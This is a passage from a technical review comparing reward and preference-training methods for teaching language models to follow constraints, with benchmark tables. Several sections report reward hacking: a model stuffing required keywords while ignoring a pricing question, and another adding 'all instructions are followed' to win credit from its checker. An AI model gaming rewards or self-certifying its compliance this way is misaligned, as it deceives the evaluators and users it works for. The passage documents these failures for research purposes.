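Experiments conflict on whether all-or-nothing rewards or partial credit works better. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick using a language model to check each requirement. On average, Maverick satisfied every requirement in 58.1% of test conversations with all-or-nothing rewards and 53.6% with partial credit, but the results varied widely by type of test. Partial credit did 8.0 points better when requirements came from earlier in a conversation, but 16.6 points worse on complex single messages, where Maverick scored well below its level before training. The paper reports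 an average of 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three scores it lists for the mixture average 52.8.

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards on three smaller models and seven tests. Partial credit did better in 17 of the 21 comparisons, though its average lead was only 0.7 points. The results may disagree because the checks differed in quality. He and colleagues suggest that their judge's errors on individual requirements made partial credit noisy, whereas Zhang and colleagues used programs to check the format constraints.

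Several other methods use partial credit, including *ImpRIF* (2026), whose reward is the fraction of constraints met.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts and checking programs. For DPO, they used their filtered pairs, in which every chosen answer met all the constraints. They started from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT and DPO.

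| Starting model | Test | DPO | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 | 8.88 |
| After SFT | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 | 3.4 |
| After DPO | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 | 9.98 |
| After DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 | 1.3 |

GRPO has a large lead on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, but only a small lead on IFBench's unseen constraints. IFBench has 300 prompts, so 3.4 points is about ten prompts and 1.3 points is about four, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows that GRPO is better at teaching familiar constraints, but gives little evidence that it teaches a more general skill.

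DPO's settings may have put it at a disadvantage. The team set β to 5, which is 50 times the default in the original DPO paper. With the standard loss, a pair would lose almost all its influence on training once the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities widened by 1. A β of 5 is less extreme if the loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, as some versions of DPO do.

The training prompts appear to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. When the team trained the same DPO-tuned model with GRPO and its full recipe, the IFBench score reached 44.6, 14 points higher than in the controlled comparison. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9.) Filtering had left the controlled comparison with mostly easier prompts. GRPO doesn't need a perfect answer in advance, so the full recipe could include harder ones. In a separate experiment, training on prompts with up to five or six constraints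 beat training on prompts with up to three, even though neither test has prompts with more than three.

### Meeting the constraints without doing the task

The full recipe raised the Tülu model's score on IFEval, which tests whether answers meet constraints, from 81.1 to 92.2. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge to compare answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues found the same trade-off when they had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the two constraint tests without showing it the constraints. GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings to the model as it was before the training.

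In an extreme example, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times and four other keywords. The trained model wrote the five required words in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers or prices. The reward covered only the constraints, so ignoring the question did not lower it.

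The team's remedy was to add a preference reward. A reward model trained on ordinary preferences gives each answer a score S, which changes the verifiable reward V as follows:

- If V is above zero and S is above 7, the final reward is V + 1.
- If V is above zero and S is 7 or lower, the final reward is V − 0.5.
- If V is zero or lower, the final reward is V.

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. A model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to where it had started, but only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. Its gain was less than half of the full recipe's on IFEval and about a quarter on IFBench. The preference reward may not account for the whole difference, because this run also used eight answers per prompt instead of 16.

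The formula could also weaken constraint training. If each constraint is worth one point, a well-written notice that meets four of the five constraints earns 5, while a dull one that meets all five earns 4.5. Training would then favour the well-written notice even though it misses a constraint, which is the mistake a hurried labeller might make.

### Adding a judge for semantic constraints

Programs cannot check whether a notice is reassuring or suits elderly readers. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. The programs give 1 if an answer meets all its format constraints and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B gives 1 if the answer meets all its semantic constraints and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A notice that meets every format constraint but has the wrong tone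 earns 0.5.

The team built about 22,000 training instructions by taking existing answers and having a language model describe constraints that those answers met. This avoids most impossible combinations of constraints, because at least one answer satisfies all the constraints in an instruction. The instructions average 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of these are semantic.

The next table shows how results varied with the checker. All runs started from Tülu 3 after SFT. The Multi-IF score is for the third turn of a conversation.

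| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and QwQ | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ checks all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ checks semantic constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs check format constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Programs and Qwen2.5-72B, which does not reason first | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Training with only programs as checkers gave the lowest score on all three tests, even on IFEval, which contains only format constraints. On CFBench, which includes many semantic constraints, the model did worse than before training. Peng and colleagues point out that this reward ignores most of the constraints in their data, so a dataset with more format constraints might give a better result. Training with QwQ as the only checker did surprisingly well on IFEval, although QwQ is much less accurate than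 a program at checking length and keywords.

The main drawback is the amount of computation that scoring requires. With QwQ running on eight graphics processors, scoring took about 80% of the time for each training step. A specially trained checker with 7 billion parameters needed only one processor, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval instead of 84.5.

### Checklists that choose the preference pairs

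A checklist can also improve DPO, by deciding which answer in a pair is better. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests:

1. Four small models answered the request, giving answers of varying quality.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the ways such answers could fail, as yes-or-no questions, and gave each question a weight.
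3. The model in training wrote two new answers.
4. The 72-billion-parameter model scored both answers on each question from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. Where a program could check the question exactly, its result counted for half the score.
5. The answer with the higher weighted average became the chosen one.

The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback but trained the model with DPO. The table compares checklists with two other ways of choosing between answers when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. FollowBench scores are all-constraints rates, InFoBench scores are per-constraint rates, and AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

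| Source of labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| The 72B model without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| The 72B model with a checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

The last two rows use the same judge and the same training loss, so comparing them nearly isolates the value of checking requirements separately. Checklists did better on every test. (Three of the five scores behind the 70.3 also appear in the paper's row for another method, which suggests a copying error.) On FollowBench instructions with five constraints, checklists raised the all-constraints rate from 54.4% to 61.8%. They made almost no difference on IFEval's strict check but raised the loose-check score by 2.3 points.

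Labels from the Skywork reward model produced the best AlpacaEval score but made the tuned model worse at IFEval and FollowBench. This is direct evidence that the choice of labels can improve general appeal while weakening constraint following, even when the training method stays the same.

Checklists can also omit important criteria. In early experiments, some models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The team therefore added an item to every checklist to check whether the response directly addresses the request in a suitable style.

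### Training against rubrics

He et al. used rubrics as the reward. Their test, AdvancedIF, has 1,645 conversations. Experts wrote both the requests and the rubrics, which average six to ten items each. The experts kept only requests that had made a model fail. GPT-5 did best, satisfying every item 77.9% of the time.

Writing rubrics by hand for a large training set would be too expensive, so the team trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write them and another to check answers against them. Before training, the checker's agreement with human experts had an F1 score of 0.515, where 1 is perfect. Training on about 5,000 expert evaluations raised it to 0.656, and reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts raised it to 0.728, level with OpenAI's o3-mini.

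Reinforcement learning with this checker raised Maverick's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. One company, Surge, supplied the writers for both the training and test prompts, so the two sets may be very similar. The gain was 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a test from another source, and only 0.1 on IFEval, where Maverick started at 89.9.

In early runs, the model also learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the checker gave it credit. The team added two items to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off in mid-sentence. He and colleagues report that this solved the problem, but they tested it only by reading examples.

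### Learning from failed answers

A model may produce no perfect answers to the hardest instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the instruction after the model has failed. If a notice is too long and lacks the phone number, their method deletes those two constraints and treats the same notice as a success for the shorter instruction, but still as a failure for the original. The method thus pairs one text with two instructions and opposite rewards, much as *Suri* and IOPO do, but its examples come from the model's own mistakes during training.

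For each instruction, the model writes six answers, and the method reuses two that failed. Early in training, the method favours failed answers in which the model was unsure of many words, to add variety. Later, it increasingly favours failed answers that met most of the constraints.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the IFEval score from 72.6 to 81.0 and the IFBench score from 26.2 to 35.8. On the same data, ordinary reinforcement learning with partial credit reached 77.3 and 31.6. Choosing the failed answers at random gave 79.5 and 33.7, so about half of the improvement over ordinary training came from reusing failures and the rest from choosing them carefully. Across three models and seven tests, the full method scored highest in all but one case.

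The exception was FollowBench, where DPO beat it with the same Qwen model. DPO otherwise did poorly, and its IFEval score with that model fell to 66.9. But GPT-5 wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen all the rejected ones, so the model may again have learned more about style than about constraints.

Training on an instruction with a constraint deleted teaches the model that an answer is acceptable without it, but the model still has to discover how to meet the constraint. If the model can never write a notice within the word limit, no rewritten instruction will provide an example of one.

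### Preference pairs for tone, programs for format

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses preference training and verifiable rewards for different constraints. Its dataset has about 31,000 instructions, 70% of them in Chinese, with an average of 7.8 constraints each.

The first stage covers semantic constraints. For each instruction, a language model writes one good answer and three worse ones, by answering versions of the instruction with half of the semantic constraints removed, all of them removed, or all of them reversed. The loss extends DPO to several rejected answers:

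loss = −log [exp(r̂⁺) / (exp(r̂⁺) + Σ exp(r̂ⱼ⁻))]

Here r̂⁺ is the implicit reward of the good answer, and the sum runs over the three worse ones. With only one worse answer, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The second stage uses GRPO, and its reward is the share of format constraints that the answer meets, as checked by a program.

The table compares this method with SFT and DPO on the same data. The IFEval and IFBench scores are from the strict checks, and the CFBench score is the share of instructions for which GPT-4.1 judged that the response met every constraint.

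| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: IFEval | IFBench | CFBench | Tülu 3 8B SFT: IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
| SFT | 75.8 | 29.2 | 44 | 77.4 | 28.6 | 33 |
| DPO | 78.1 | 35.2 | 45 | 78.2 | 32.9 | 32 |
| First stage only | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 | 80.1 | 35.0 | 33 |
| Second stage only | 80.2 | 37.8 | 45 | 85.1 | 42.2 | 33 |
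| Both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

The two stages together beat either one alone by a wide margin on the format tests, but the results for semantic constraints are weaker. The paper's text reports an average gain of 17.0 points over DPO on CFBench for the Qwen model, but the average gain calculated from its main table is 4.3. With Tülu, the full method scores only two points higher than plain SFT on the all-constraints rate, the same on the per-constraint rate, and one point lower on a third CFBench score, which accounts for the constraints' priority.

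The results come from single runs, so small differences could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also used IFEval to choose which version of each model to keep, which makes the IFEval scores slightly too high. This does not affect the scores on IFBench, where the Tülu model gained 17.4 points over DPO.

Separating the two kinds of constraint also helped. When the team trained Qwen on all the constraints together, reinforcement learning alone gave scores of 81.6 on IFEval and 41.3 on IFBench. Adding preference training raised IFEval to 84.5 but left IFBench almost unchanged, at 41.1. Using each method only for its own kind of constraint added another 2.5 points on IFEval and 3.1 on IFBench.

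### Whether preference tuning is still necessary

Verifiable rewards can teach format constraints without preference tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues applied these rewards directly to a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned only to predict text, and had it reason before answering. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, higher than their best Tülu model. But its AlpacaEval score was 1.1, and it solved only 15.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so few people would want to use it as an assistant.

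Peng and colleagues' comparison is fairer because their model had already been through SFT. It beat the finished Tülu 3, which had also trained on about 271,000 preference pairs, by 84.5 to 79.7 on IFEval and by 54.7 to 48.9 on SysBench, a test of system prompts. But it scored 22.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 39.9 for Tülu 3. Checking each constraint worked well in place of preference pairs for teaching constraints, but poorly for teaching the qualities that make people or LLM judges like an answer.

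Most of these methods build on preference tuning. The checklist method uses DPO, *STAIF* begins with a form of DPO, and the preference reward that brought the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score back up came from an ordinary reward model. This fits Lambert's account, in which current reasoning models still undergo RLHF as well as training on verifiable rewards.
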